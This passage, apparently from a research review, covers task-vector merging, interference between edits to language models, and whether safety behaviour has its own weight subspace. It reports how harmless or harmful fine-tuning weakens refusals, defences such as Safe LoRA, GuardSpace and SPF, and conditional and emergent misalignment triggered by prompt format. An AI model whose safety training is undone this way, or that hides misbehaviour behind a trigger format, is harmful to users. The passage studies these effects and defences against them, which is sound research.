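An ablation that removes the intended ability can also damage others. Zeroing the code neurons reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. Each test used only 150 problems, but the effect appeared in all three models. It also fits the finding by Han and colleagues that code and arithmetic use overlapping neurons.

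### Sparsity and modules in small networks

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, studied whether sparsity makes modules form. They trained networks with three hidden layers to compute five functions of two 7-bit numbers at once: $a + b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a + b)$. Training included an L1 penalty on the weights, which pushes unneeded weights to zero. Unlike methods that train a network to be separable, the penalty does not set boundaries between modules.

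To find modules, they silenced one weight at a time and recorded how much each function's output changed. For each function, they then selected roughly the most important quarter of the weights in each layer. If a selected weight has importance shares $p_1, \dots, p_5$ across the five functions, its specialisation is

$$\frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - 1/5}{1 - 1/5},$$

which is 0 when the shares are equal and 1 when the weight matters for only one function. The modularity score of a layer averages this over the selected weights, giving more important weights a larger say.

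After 5,000 passes through the training data, the median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.28 without the penalty, 0.48 with a weak penalty and 0.88 with a penalty five times as strong. With the stronger penalty, the score had been 0.52 after 1,000 passes. The first layer stayed much less specialised, which suggests that the functions share early processing. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without making them exactly zero, gave larger subnetworks and lower scores in the deeper layers, so sparsity seems to matter more than small weights.

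To test the modules, Shi and colleagues zeroed all weights except those selected for one function. Under the stronger L1 penalty, each subnetwork computed its own function almost as well as the full network did. The subnetworks could also be combined without retraining. Feeding the output of the addition subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork computed $a(a + b)$, in some settings as accurately as the full network did.

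The subnetworks also kept some accuracy on functions they were not selected for. Some overlap makes sense, since $a(a + b)$ involves both addition and multiplication. The size of the overlap is hard to judge, though, because accuracy is measured on individual output bits. The full network got as few as 78% of the bits right on $a(a + b)$, and random guessing would get half of them right, or about 64% of the full network's accuracy. In a separate experiment, the training gave one function five times the usual weight. The subnetworks did 16 to 19 points better on their own function than on the other four when that function was $ab$ or $a(a + b)$, but the difference was much smaller when it was $a^2$ or $b^2$.

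These tests show only that the subnetworks are sufficient, so they are not double dissociations. Shi and colleagues also selected and tested the subnetworks on the same held-out data, which may overstate their performance on new inputs. Each function had its own output units, which makes specialisation near the output easier than in a language model, where all tasks share one output layer.

### Learned masks and knowledge-critical subnetworks

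*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) took earlier researchers' method of training masks to find subnetworks and applied it to whole trained networks. Gradient descent trains a mask over the network's fixed weights to select which ones to keep for a given function. These masks select parts of the original network, unlike masks that recover one task from merged weights.

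The results were mixed. Csordás and colleagues found that most subnetworks were not reused across tasks, so a network may learn the same operation more than once and might keep the capability after one copy is removed. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks on rules with two conditions, learned a mask for one condition, then inverted it to remove that subnetwork. They found that vision and language models often split such rules into separate subnetworks.

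Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, used masks to remove small sets of facts from GPT-2 models. They trained each mask to suppress the target facts, preserve other facts and general language ability, and remove as few weights as possible. The table shows the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probability to the correct word, for facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings:

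| Removed from GPT-2 | Target facts | Other facts | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected weights (1.4%) | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights (1.4%) | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Selected neurons (4.7%) | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |

Removing individual weights preserved other facts much better than removing whole neurons. But each WordNet target set contained only 11 to 19 facts, while the mask had millions of adjustable entries, so a mask could suppress a few answers without finding where the network stores the facts. Models still struggled with questions that needed the removed knowledge after further fine-tuning, which is some evidence against this possibility.

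Learned masks may show almost no separation between closely related tasks. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) examined a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards different species. All the tasks shared 98% of the weights that any of them used, and only about 1.5% were used by a single task. About 85% of these task-specific weights were on connections from the inputs that tell the network which species to find, so they seem to signal which task to do rather than form a separate module for it. The high overlap may also reflect weak pruning, since the procedure removed only a third of the network's weights.

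### Why modular activations and disentangled weights can come apart

Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons would let a network learn about one domain without overwriting another. This would make weight disentanglement more likely, but modular activations do not guarantee it. Consider a network with two hidden neurons, each used by one task:

$$f = u\,h_A + v\,h_B, \qquad h_A = s\,a(x), \quad h_B = s\,b(x)$$

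On task A's inputs, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and on task B's inputs, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. All three weights start at 1, so the output is 1 on both tasks. Removing either neuron reduces the output on its own task to 0 and doesn't change the output on the other, which is a perfect double dissociation. Suppose the network is then fine-tuned on task A with a target output of 2. Gradient descent increases $s$ and $u$ equally until both reach about 1.41. This also raises the output on task B from 1 to 1.41, because both neurons depend on $s$. Changing only $u$ would have avoided this, but that solution fits task A's data no better.

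The reverse case needs only one hidden neuron:

$$f = r\,h, \qquad h = p\,a(x) + q\,b(x)$$

If fine-tuning leaves the output weight $r$ fixed, as in the CLIP benchmark, task A changes only $p$ and task B changes only $q$. The output is $rp$ on task A and $rq$ on task B, so the task vectors are perfectly disentangled. But removing the only hidden neuron destroys both tasks, and no rotation or other linear map can split its single dimension into two.

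Modules found by ablation are therefore only indirect evidence about task vectors. A more direct test would be to fine-tune one of Han and colleagues' models on several tasks and add the task vectors in pairs. If separate neurons protect against interference, the disentanglement error should be lower for pairs of tasks from different domains than for pairs from the same domain.

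## How interference between edits to a language model depends on the prompt

Weight disentanglement assumes that each input belongs to at most one task, which suits the CLIP benchmark but not language models. For example, a request for a program that steals passwords is both a code prompt and a safety prompt, and an engineer would want both the code and safety task vectors to affect the answer.

### Why separate image datasets are an easy case

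An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so a small disturbance often leaves its output unchanged. A language model picks every token from the same vocabulary, whatever the task. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next, so a small disturbance early in an answer can change the rest.

Language tasks also share skills. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, attribute the poor performance of many merged language models to overlapping instruction-following components. A model fine-tuned on code and one fine-tuned on summaries both learn to follow instructions, so the sum of their weight changes includes the instruction-following change twice.

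Edits for very different skills can still interfere at a few tokens. *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied merges of a reasoning model, which writes its thoughts between two special markers before answering, with an instruction-tuned model, which only answers. The main directions of the two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with similarities below 0.1 in every layer. Yet a plain merge could omit the closing marker, so that the thoughts became mixed into the answer, which can break an instruction about the answer's length.

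### The interaction ratio

Zhu and colleagues measure interference without assigning prompts to tasks. They run the same prompt through the pre-trained model, a model with each vector alone and a model with both. Each model gives every token a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$. If the two vectors did not interact, their changes to the logits would add up:

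$$\ell_{\text{add}} = \ell_A + \ell_B - \ell_0$$

Softmax turns this prediction into probabilities $p_{\text{add}}$. Zhu and colleagues compare them with the merged model's actual probabilities $p_{AB}$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions $p$ and $q$ lie from their average $m$:

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac12 \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{m_v} + \tfrac12 \sum_v q_v \ln\frac{q_v}{m_v}, \qquad m = \tfrac12(p + q)$$

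The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The interaction ratio divides it by the total shift from the pre-trained model's probabilities $p_0$:

$$R = \frac{\text{mean JSD}(p_{AB},\, p_{\text{add}})}{\text{mean JSD}(p_{AB},\, p_0)}$$

Both means cover all prompts of one type and 36 pairs of coefficients between 0.2 and 1.2. The main results use only the first token of the answer.

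This example uses invented numbers and a vocabulary of three words. The prompt is a request for code, and the pre-trained model gives all three words the same logit.

| | "return" | "print" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained logits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logits with the code vector | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Logits with the safety vector | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted logits with both | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Actual logits with both | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
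| Predicted probabilities | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| Actual probabilities | 57% | 8% | 35% |

The merged model is more likely to begin a refusal than one would predict from the separate changes. The divergence between the last two rows is 0.0064, and the divergence between the actual probabilities and the pre-trained model's probabilities of one third each is 0.0591, so $R$ is about 11%.

Like other measures of interaction, the ratio leaves out leakage. The safety vector alone raises the probability of "Sorry" from 33% to 58% on this code prompt, but the ratio does not count this increase because the prediction already includes it.

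Adding logits is also only one way to define additivity. It is a sensible choice, because adding the changes in probability instead would give "print" an impossible probability of about −1.5%. But another valid definition could give a different ratio for the same models.

### Results for code, math and safety

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Most task vectors came from rank-16 LoRA, trained on 3,000 examples per task, but one experiment fine-tuned all the weights of the smallest model. The researchers trained on each task three times with different random seeds. They rescaled the vectors to a common length, because a short vector might appear to combine well simply by changing the model little.

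Their main comparison was between two pairs with the same code vector, code plus math and code plus safety. They tested each pair on 60 prompts of each type. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-weight model:

| Prompts | Pair | Interaction | Total shift | Ratio $R$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Code + math | 0.0023 | 0.081 | 2.9 |
| Math | Code + safety | 0.0055 | 0.186 | 3.0 |
| Code | Code + math | 0.0035 | 0.140 | 2.5 |
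| Code | Code + safety | 0.0166 | 0.197 | 8.5 |
| Instruction | Code + math | 0.0011 | 0.063 | 1.7 |
| Instruction | Code + safety | 0.0163 | 0.175 | 9.3 |
| Safety | Code + math | 0.0020 | 0.047 | 4.2 |
| Safety | Code + safety | 0.0192 | 0.310 | 6.2 |

Code plus safety had the higher ratio by 6.0 percentage points on code prompts and 7.6 on instruction prompts, but by only 0.1 on math prompts. The weights were the same in all these tests, so a single number could not describe the pair's interference.

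On math prompts, the interaction between the code and safety vectors was 2.4 times as large as the interaction between the code and math vectors. The total shift was also 2.3 times as large, so the ratio of interaction to total shift was almost the same for both pairs. This near-zero difference also depends on measuring only the first token. When the researchers measured whole reference answers to public math problems, the difference was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 2.9.

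The difference between the two pairs appeared in every model, but its size varied. The table shows it in percentage points, and a dash means the researchers did not run that test.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Math | Code | Instruction | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | LoRA | 0.5 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | All weights | – | 4.4 | 3.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | LoRA | 0.1 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
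| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 2.0 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | – | 4.9 | 5.3 | – |

All the 95% intervals exclude zero on code and instruction prompts. The interaction persisted at larger model size, and the 7-billion-weight model showed a small difference even on math prompts.

A high ratio need not mean that two tasks conflict. Combining a code vector with a random direction of the same length gave ratios of 0.1% to 0.5%. Combining two code vectors from different seeds gave 9.3% on code prompts, slightly more than combining code and safety vectors, although Zhu and colleagues had predicted a value near the bottom of the scale. Two vectors for the same task push the model in similar directions, but adding the second need not double the model's response. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) instead defines interference as the variance between task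 vectors. This variance is zero for two identical vectors, however strongly they change the model, while their ratio can be high.

### Predictions for unseen pairs

To test whether the pattern extends to new tasks, Zhu and colleagues wrote down predictions before training vectors for summarisation and translation. They expected high interference when either new task was paired with safety or instruction-following, and low interference when it was paired with math. Each of the four pairs expected to have high interference had a higher average ratio than both pairs expected to have low interference.

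This is encouraging but fairly weak statistical evidence. The pairs share task vectors, so the comparisons are not independent. Zhu and colleagues checked the result by shuffling the task labels behind the predictions, but only 12 distinct arrangements exist, so even a perfect score gives a p-value of 1/12, or 0.083. The gap between the high and low groups was also narrow. The lowest pair in the high group averaged 9.4%, and the highest pair in the low group averaged 8.5%.

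The averages cover six types of prompt, and the accuracy of the predictions varied between them. The predictions were right in every comparison on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, and in 75% of comparisons on translation prompts. They were right in 50% on code prompts and 37.5% on math prompts, which is no better than chance. An engineer could use such predictions to decide which pairs to test first, but would still need to test them on each type of prompt.

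The task labels were still more useful than simple summaries of the weights, which failed to predict the ratios of unseen pairs. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *PermDoRA* that the angles between updates to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B poorly predicted how well the updates combined. But their test could hardly have revealed a difference, because the merged models answered only about 0.5% and 1.2% of the factual questions correctly.

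### The effect of the prompt template

People usually test language models with prompts inside a template, which adds fixed text around the user's request. Zhu and colleagues had trained their vectors with the Alpaca template, which introduces the request as an instruction and marks where the response begins. They took 60 public code prompts and presented them to the same merged 1.5-billion-weight models in three formats:

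| Format of the same 60 prompts | Code + safety minus code + math (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 6.9 | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Alpaca, used in training | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| ChatML, not used in training | 12.5 | 7.7 to 20.9 |

The training template cut the difference about twentyfold. ChatML, the model's own chat format, left it intact, although the researchers had predicted that ChatML would also eliminate the difference. The reduction therefore seems to depend on using the template the vectors were trained with, not on the prompt looking like a chat.

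*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a follow-up by Zhu alone, attributes the drop in the ratio to its denominator, the total shift. The Alpaca template increased the total shift from 0.025 to 0.32, about thirteenfold, while the interaction stayed about the same or grew. An interaction of 0.002 would be 8% of the first shift but 0.6% of the second. A plausible reason for the larger shift is that the vectors come from training in this format, so it brings out their full effect. Two other instruction templates also increased the shift and lowered the ratio. Unrelated text of the same length increased both the interaction and the shift, so it had no consistent effect on the ratio.

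The interaction therefore remains when the template is used, but it looks small beside a larger effect. It looks small only when few vectors are merged. With the Alpaca template and coefficients of 1, the ratio was 0.3% for two vectors, 20% for four and 82% for six.

### Interaction and failed merges

The follow-up also tested whether the interaction causes merges to fail. Adding six vectors with a coefficient of 1.5 lowered the average code score of the 1.5-billion-weight model from about 0.91 to 0.42. Zhu then subtracted the interaction from the merged model's activations, leaving the sum of the vectors' separate effects. Doing this once, just before the output, did not change the score, while doing it at every token gave scores of 0.25 to 0.39.

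The vectors' separate effects were therefore enough to ruin the model. On a code prompt, the effects of the other five vectors are leakage, which the interaction ratio is designed to exclude. This agrees with the image experiments, in which a penalty on leakage improved the results of adding vectors more than near-linear behaviour did.

The ratio also failed to identify the best way to merge the six vectors. In the table, activation distance is how far the merged model's activations are from the specialists'. Trimming keeps the largest 20% of each vector's entries, while DARE drops 90% of the entries at random and scales up the rest.

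| Method | Code score | Ratio $R$ | Activation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
| Plain addition | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

The best method had the highest ratio, in large part because each method defines its own additive prediction. When Zhu used one prediction for all four, their ratios differed by no more than 0.015, so the ratio barely helped identify which merge worked. Activation distance ranked the methods correctly, and did so again on a 7-billion-weight model tested on math problems and programs. With only four methods, a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of being right, so activation distance needs testing on more methods.

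### What a benchmark can miss

Engineers mostly judge merged models by benchmark accuracy. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merged models based on task arithmetic often outperform the best of the fine-tuned models they combine. The merged models' weights also stayed very close to the pre-trained model's, which limits both the harm and the benefit of merging.

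A benchmark's results for an edit apply only to prompts like the ones it contains. If the benchmark uses the training template, a merge of two vectors can pass even though the vectors interact noticeably on plain prompts or in another chat format. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing on unformatted prompts like those users will send, and comparing the merge with another pair that includes one of the same vectors.

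They also ran the programs that their merged models wrote. The difference between the two pairs was 4.1 points on one set of 164 problems (interval −2.4 to 12.6) and −0.1 points on another set of 378 (interval −2.7 to 2.4). They conclude that such tests miss the interaction, but this is too strong because the first test was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The experiments also don't show that the interaction on plain prompts makes any answer worse, since removing it barely changed how closely the merged model matched its code specialist.

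Testing only on prompts unlike the training data can also miss problems. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. On standard questions, at most about 2% of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. The rate was 31% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code. The model was fine-tuned once and not merged, so the result concerns hidden effects of training, not interaction between vectors. Still, testing in the format closest to the training data revealed the problem here, whereas it concealed one in the merging experiments.

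Language models are normally somewhat sensitive to prompt format. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared five phrasings of the same factual questions on 31 language models and found large differences in how often the models relied on memory, especially in newer ones. A change in score between two templates is therefore not evidence of interference unless the pre-trained model and the specialists are also tested on both templates.

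Wording also matters for deletions, but its effect varies. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models which had apparently forgotten a claim made far fewer errors on new questions. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), new wordings changed measured forgetting by no more than four percentage points, but changed scores on knowledge that the models should have kept by up to 20.7 points. A test of a deletion therefore needs new wordings for both the knowledge that should be gone and the knowledge that should remain.

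## Whether safety behaviour has its own subspace of the weights

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning often weakens the refusals, even when the new data are harmless. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on general instructions and answers, and its average harmfulness score rose from 1.06 to 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5.

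Many researchers hope to stop fine-tuning from undoing safety training by separating safety from other behaviour in the weights. Safety training changes the weights along certain directions. If those directions are few, and changes along them affect safety much more than anything else, an engineer could find them once and prevent all later fine-tuning from changing the weights along them. Customers could then adapt the model to their own tasks, and it would still refuse harmful requests even if their data contained harmful examples.

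### Safe LoRA

Hsu and colleagues took the directions from models that companies had already released. For each layer, they subtracted the weights of the base model from those of the chat model to get an alignment matrix $V$. This matrix contains everything the model learned in chat training, including how to follow instructions. They then fine-tuned the chat model with LoRA and multiplied each layer's update $\Delta W$ by

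$$C = \frac{V V^\top}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

Safe LoRA replaces an update $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$ if the cosine between the two is below a threshold. This keeps the part of the update that lies along the alignment directions and discards the rest, on the assumption that movement within the alignment subspace preserves safety. Most later methods do the opposite and block movement along the directions they associate with safety.

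The most convincing test used a summarisation dataset mixed with harmful examples. Ordinary LoRA raised the summary score from 34% to 50.7%, but also raised harmfulness from 1.06 to 2.63. Projecting seven layers, about 11% of those trained, brought harmfulness down to 1.30 and left the summary score at 49.8%.

It is less clear that the alignment directions are responsible for this result. A true projection multiplies each direction by 0 or 1, whereas $C$ multiplies the directions of $V$ by factors that add up to $\lVert V \rVert_F$. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, these factors would average 1 only if $\lVert V \rVert_F$ were 4,096, far larger than for a typical fine-tuning change. Multiplying by $C$ therefore probably shrinks most of the update to almost nothing.

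The results on purely harmful data fit this explanation. After Hsu and colleagues projected every layer, harmfulness was 1.055 and general answer quality was 6.34 out of 10, compared with 1.058 and 6.31 before any fine-tuning. Deleting the whole update would have given nearly the same scores. For the summarisation test, a useful control would be to delete the updates in the same seven layers instead of projecting them with the alignment matrix.

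### Keeping outputs on harmful prompts fixed

Safe LoRA did less well in a later comparison. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on math problems mixed with harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 2.4% to 56.0% with ordinary LoRA, to 36.0% with Safe LoRA, and to 3.6% with their own method, GuardSpace.

GuardSpace starts from the inputs that should trigger a refusal. Zhang, Yang and colleagues run several hundred harmful prompts through the model and collect the activations $X$ that enter each layer. They then build a projector $P$ onto the input directions that these activations do not use, so that $PX = 0$. Fine-tuning can only make updates of the form $\Delta W P$, which gives

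$$(W + \Delta W P)\,X = W X$$

The layer's output on those prompts stays the same whatever the model learns. If this holds in every layer that fine-tuning changes, the network's output on those prompts also stays the same. This is the no-leakage condition from the definition of weight disentanglement, applied one layer at a time.

Several hundred prompts may leave few input directions completely unused. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) instead allows updates along directions in which the activations vary little, which makes the guarantee approximate. It also constrains the activations.

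GuardSpace has a second component, which is closer to the original hope. It splits the pre-trained weights into parts that matter more or less on harmful prompts, freezes the more important parts and starts the LoRA update from the least important ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the two components separately:

| Starts from less safety-relevant weights | Uses the projector | Harmful answers (%) | Math accuracy (%) |
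|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| Yes | No | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| No | Yes | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 3.6 | 28.0 |

The projector accounts for almost all of the protection, and splitting the weights by their relevance to safety does little by itself. When the projector was built from 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were harmful, but with more than about 220 prompts the share fell to between 4% and 6%. The test prompts were not among those used to build the projector, so the protection extends to new prompts, but it may not extend to requests that produce very different activations.

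Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, accept that safety is spread over many weights and try to concentrate it by changing coordinates. They find the main directions $U$ of the inputs to each weight matrix on harmful prompts followed by refusals, then rewrite the matrix as $\widetilde{W} = WU$. Each entry of $\widetilde{W}$ gives one neuron's response to one of these directions. They freeze the 10% of entries that most affect the loss on refusals and train the rest.

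After ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on math problems, attempts to get around its refusals succeeded 20.8% of the time. Freezing the most important weights in the original coordinates cut this to 9.2%, and doing so in the new coordinates cut it to 6.9%. Math accuracy was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0% respectively. Most of the safety benefit came from freezing important weights, and using the new coordinates made the model slightly safer but slightly less accurate. The coordinates mattered more in a separate test on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, where the success rate was 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.0% with freezing in the original coordinates and 14.7% with freezing in the new ones. On the newer Gemma-2-9B, the method lowered the rate only from 5.4% to 5.0%.

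### Finding the safety directions again at every step

The proponents' strongest results come from a method that does not assume fixed directions. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls it safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). At each training step, SPF computes one gradient for the new task and another for a single example of a refusal. If the two gradients conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, SPF removes about ten main directions of the refusal gradient from the task gradient. Otherwise it leaves the step unchanged.

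| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers before (%) | After ordinary fine-tuning (%) | After SPF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Harmful | 23.6 | 98.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful | 12.1 | 98.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Math | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 12.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 |

SPF barely reduced task performance compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama's math accuracy was 84.7% with SPF and 84.9% without it, up from 76.7% before fine-tuning. However, Mistral gave far fewer harmful answers after learning math with SPF than before, so the training must have strengthened its refusals rather than just preserved them. The model might also refuse some harmless requests as a result.

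Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that ten directions account for 85% of the squared size of Llama's refusal gradients, compared with 45% for math and 35% for code, and they take this as evidence that safety occupies a small subspace. But refusals are short and resemble one another. A layer's gradient cannot have more independent directions than there are tokens in the examples, and similar tokens reduce the number further. A set of short, repetitive answers about cooking might give equally compact gradients.

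Their proof that SPF barely slows learning also fits poorly with their measurements. The proof assumes that the safety directions are randomly oriented relative to the task gradient, in which case removing ten directions out of several thousand would have very little effect on learning. But they find that the safety and task gradients often point in opposing directions. The small effect on learning in their experiments supports the method better than the proof does.

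Engineers can also protect other abilities from safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses gradients for general abilities to estimate a subspace, then removes the part of each safety gradient that lies in it. It updates the subspace as training proceeds. Both approaches require an engineer to find the directions that matter at the current weights, but they don't require safety to have a fixed subspace.

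### Testing whether the directions are specific to safety

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether safety behaviour has its own subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They took possible safety directions from two sources. The first was the difference in weights between each released chat model and its base model, as in Safe LoRA. The second was the change in weights from training the base model only on safe answers. This change should contain less general instruction-following.

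Singular value decomposition gives the main output directions $U_k$ of such an update in each layer. For a later fine-tuning update $\Delta$, the part inside and the part outside this subspace are

$$P_k \Delta \quad \text{and} \quad (I - P_k)\Delta, \qquad P_k = U_k U_k^\top$$

For example, if a two-output layer has one safety direction, $(1, 0)$, the first part is the top row of the update matrix and the second part is the bottom row. Ponkshe and colleagues added the parts back to the chat model one at a time. As controls, they used randomly chosen directions from the same safety update and directions from a random matrix.

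The researchers first fine-tuned each model separately on math problems and on harmful answers. The share of an update's squared length inside the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions. This share was the same for math and harmful updates, and the same in random subspaces, so neither kind of learning was concentrated along the supposed safety directions. But these directions did affect behaviour more than random ones. The table shows the results for the released chat models when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions. Harmfulness runs from 1 to 5, and the random column uses directions from a random matrix.

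| Model | Math accuracy, before → full update (%) | Main directions (%) | Random directions (%) | Harmfulness, before → full update | Main directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 → 36 | 21 | 17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 → 61 | 53 | 50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 → 72 | 64 | 63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 81 | 74 | 75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
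| Llama-2-7B | 20 → 30 | 24 | 23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the main directions make both useful and harmful updates more effective, so they reflect general learning rather than safety. Results from the two smallest models support this well. In the three larger models, the main directions clearly amplified the harmful update but raised or lowered math accuracy by only a point. With three-quarters of the directions, the math advantage on Qwen2.5-3B grew to three points, so the small differences may partly reflect rounding and limited room for improvement. Still, these results do not rule out that the directions are partly specific to safety.

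In an experiment closer to practical use, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the safety subspace. Math accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the subspace's main directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random directions, but it reduced math accuracy faster. Targeting these directions was therefore no better than deleting random parts of the update.

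General damage to the models does not explain the results. In the two models the researchers checked, scores on a broad knowledge test stayed almost constant, and the models rarely refused harmless requests. Neither projecting single layers nor switching to safety training by direct preference optimization separated safety from learning.

### Comparing the updates with one another

A safety subspace might exist outside the main directions of the safety update. To look for it, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates in pairs. For each update, they took the fewest output directions that contain a chosen share of its squared length. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain these directions for two updates, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ columns, the overlap score is

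$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

The score is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one subspace contains the other. For random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, it averages $\max(k_1, k_2)/d$. Two random subspaces with 100 and 200 directions in a layer with 2,000 outputs would therefore score about 0.10.

Safety training and harmful fine-tuning change refusals in opposite ways, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap more than any other pair. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the safety and harmful updates never overlapped most. The useful and harmful updates were the most similar in the released chat models, while the useful and safety updates were the most similar in the models trained only on safe answers.

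The first result may instead arise because the useful and harmful updates started from the same weights and used the same training settings, whereas the companies' chat training was much longer. This does not explain the second result, in which the safety and useful updates were the most similar pair even though they started from different weights.

A more serious limitation is that the overlap score compares only output directions. Suppose one update responds to harmful prompts and another to math problems, and both change the output along the same direction. The score would be 1 even if neither update changed the output on the other's inputs. GuardSpace relies on this separation by input.

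Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on math problems with those on two sets of harmful prompts. Activations on the two harmful sets were not consistently more similar to each other than to those on the math problems. This is evidence against a region of activations reserved for harmful requests, but GuardSpace doesn't depend on such a region. The input directions it blocks can serve many purposes, as long as the remaining directions are enough to learn the new task. When 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, GuardSpace kept harmful answers at 2.4%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary LoRA, with almost the same math accuracy. A task whose prompts closely resemble harmful ones, such as computer security, would be a harder test.

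Ponkshe and colleagues show that the main output directions of a safety update do not isolate safety in models of up to 7 billion weights. Their broader claim that subspace defences face fundamental limits goes further than this evidence. They acknowledge that they did not test non-linear structure or closed commercial models, and subspaces found in other ways might behave differently. Their results are compatible with experiments in which changing one direction in a fixed model's activations turns refusals on or off, because such a direction need not stay the same after fine-tuning.

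The safety training method may also matter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the main directions of safety-training updates with those of the model's existing weights. Similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The LoRA updates were larger but shifted activations on harmless prompts less. These smaller shifts are better evidence than the low similarities that the LoRA updates had little effect outside safety behaviour.

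### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause safety damage that is harder to trace to any one task. In emergent misalignment, narrow training on material such as insecure code or bad medical advice makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which amounts to severe leakage. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, restrict the term to cases where both the question and the bad content fall outside the training topic and the change is not just a loss of ability. Under this definition, a model trained to give bad medical advice does not count as emergently misaligned if it only gives more of that advice.

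Researchers disagree about the cause. One proposal is that the training strengthens a misaligned persona that the model can already represent, meaning a general tendency to write like a reckless or malicious person. Measured rates of misbehaviour depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the thresholds. Domingues and colleagues found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways, so a single rate is best used to compare conditions within one experiment.

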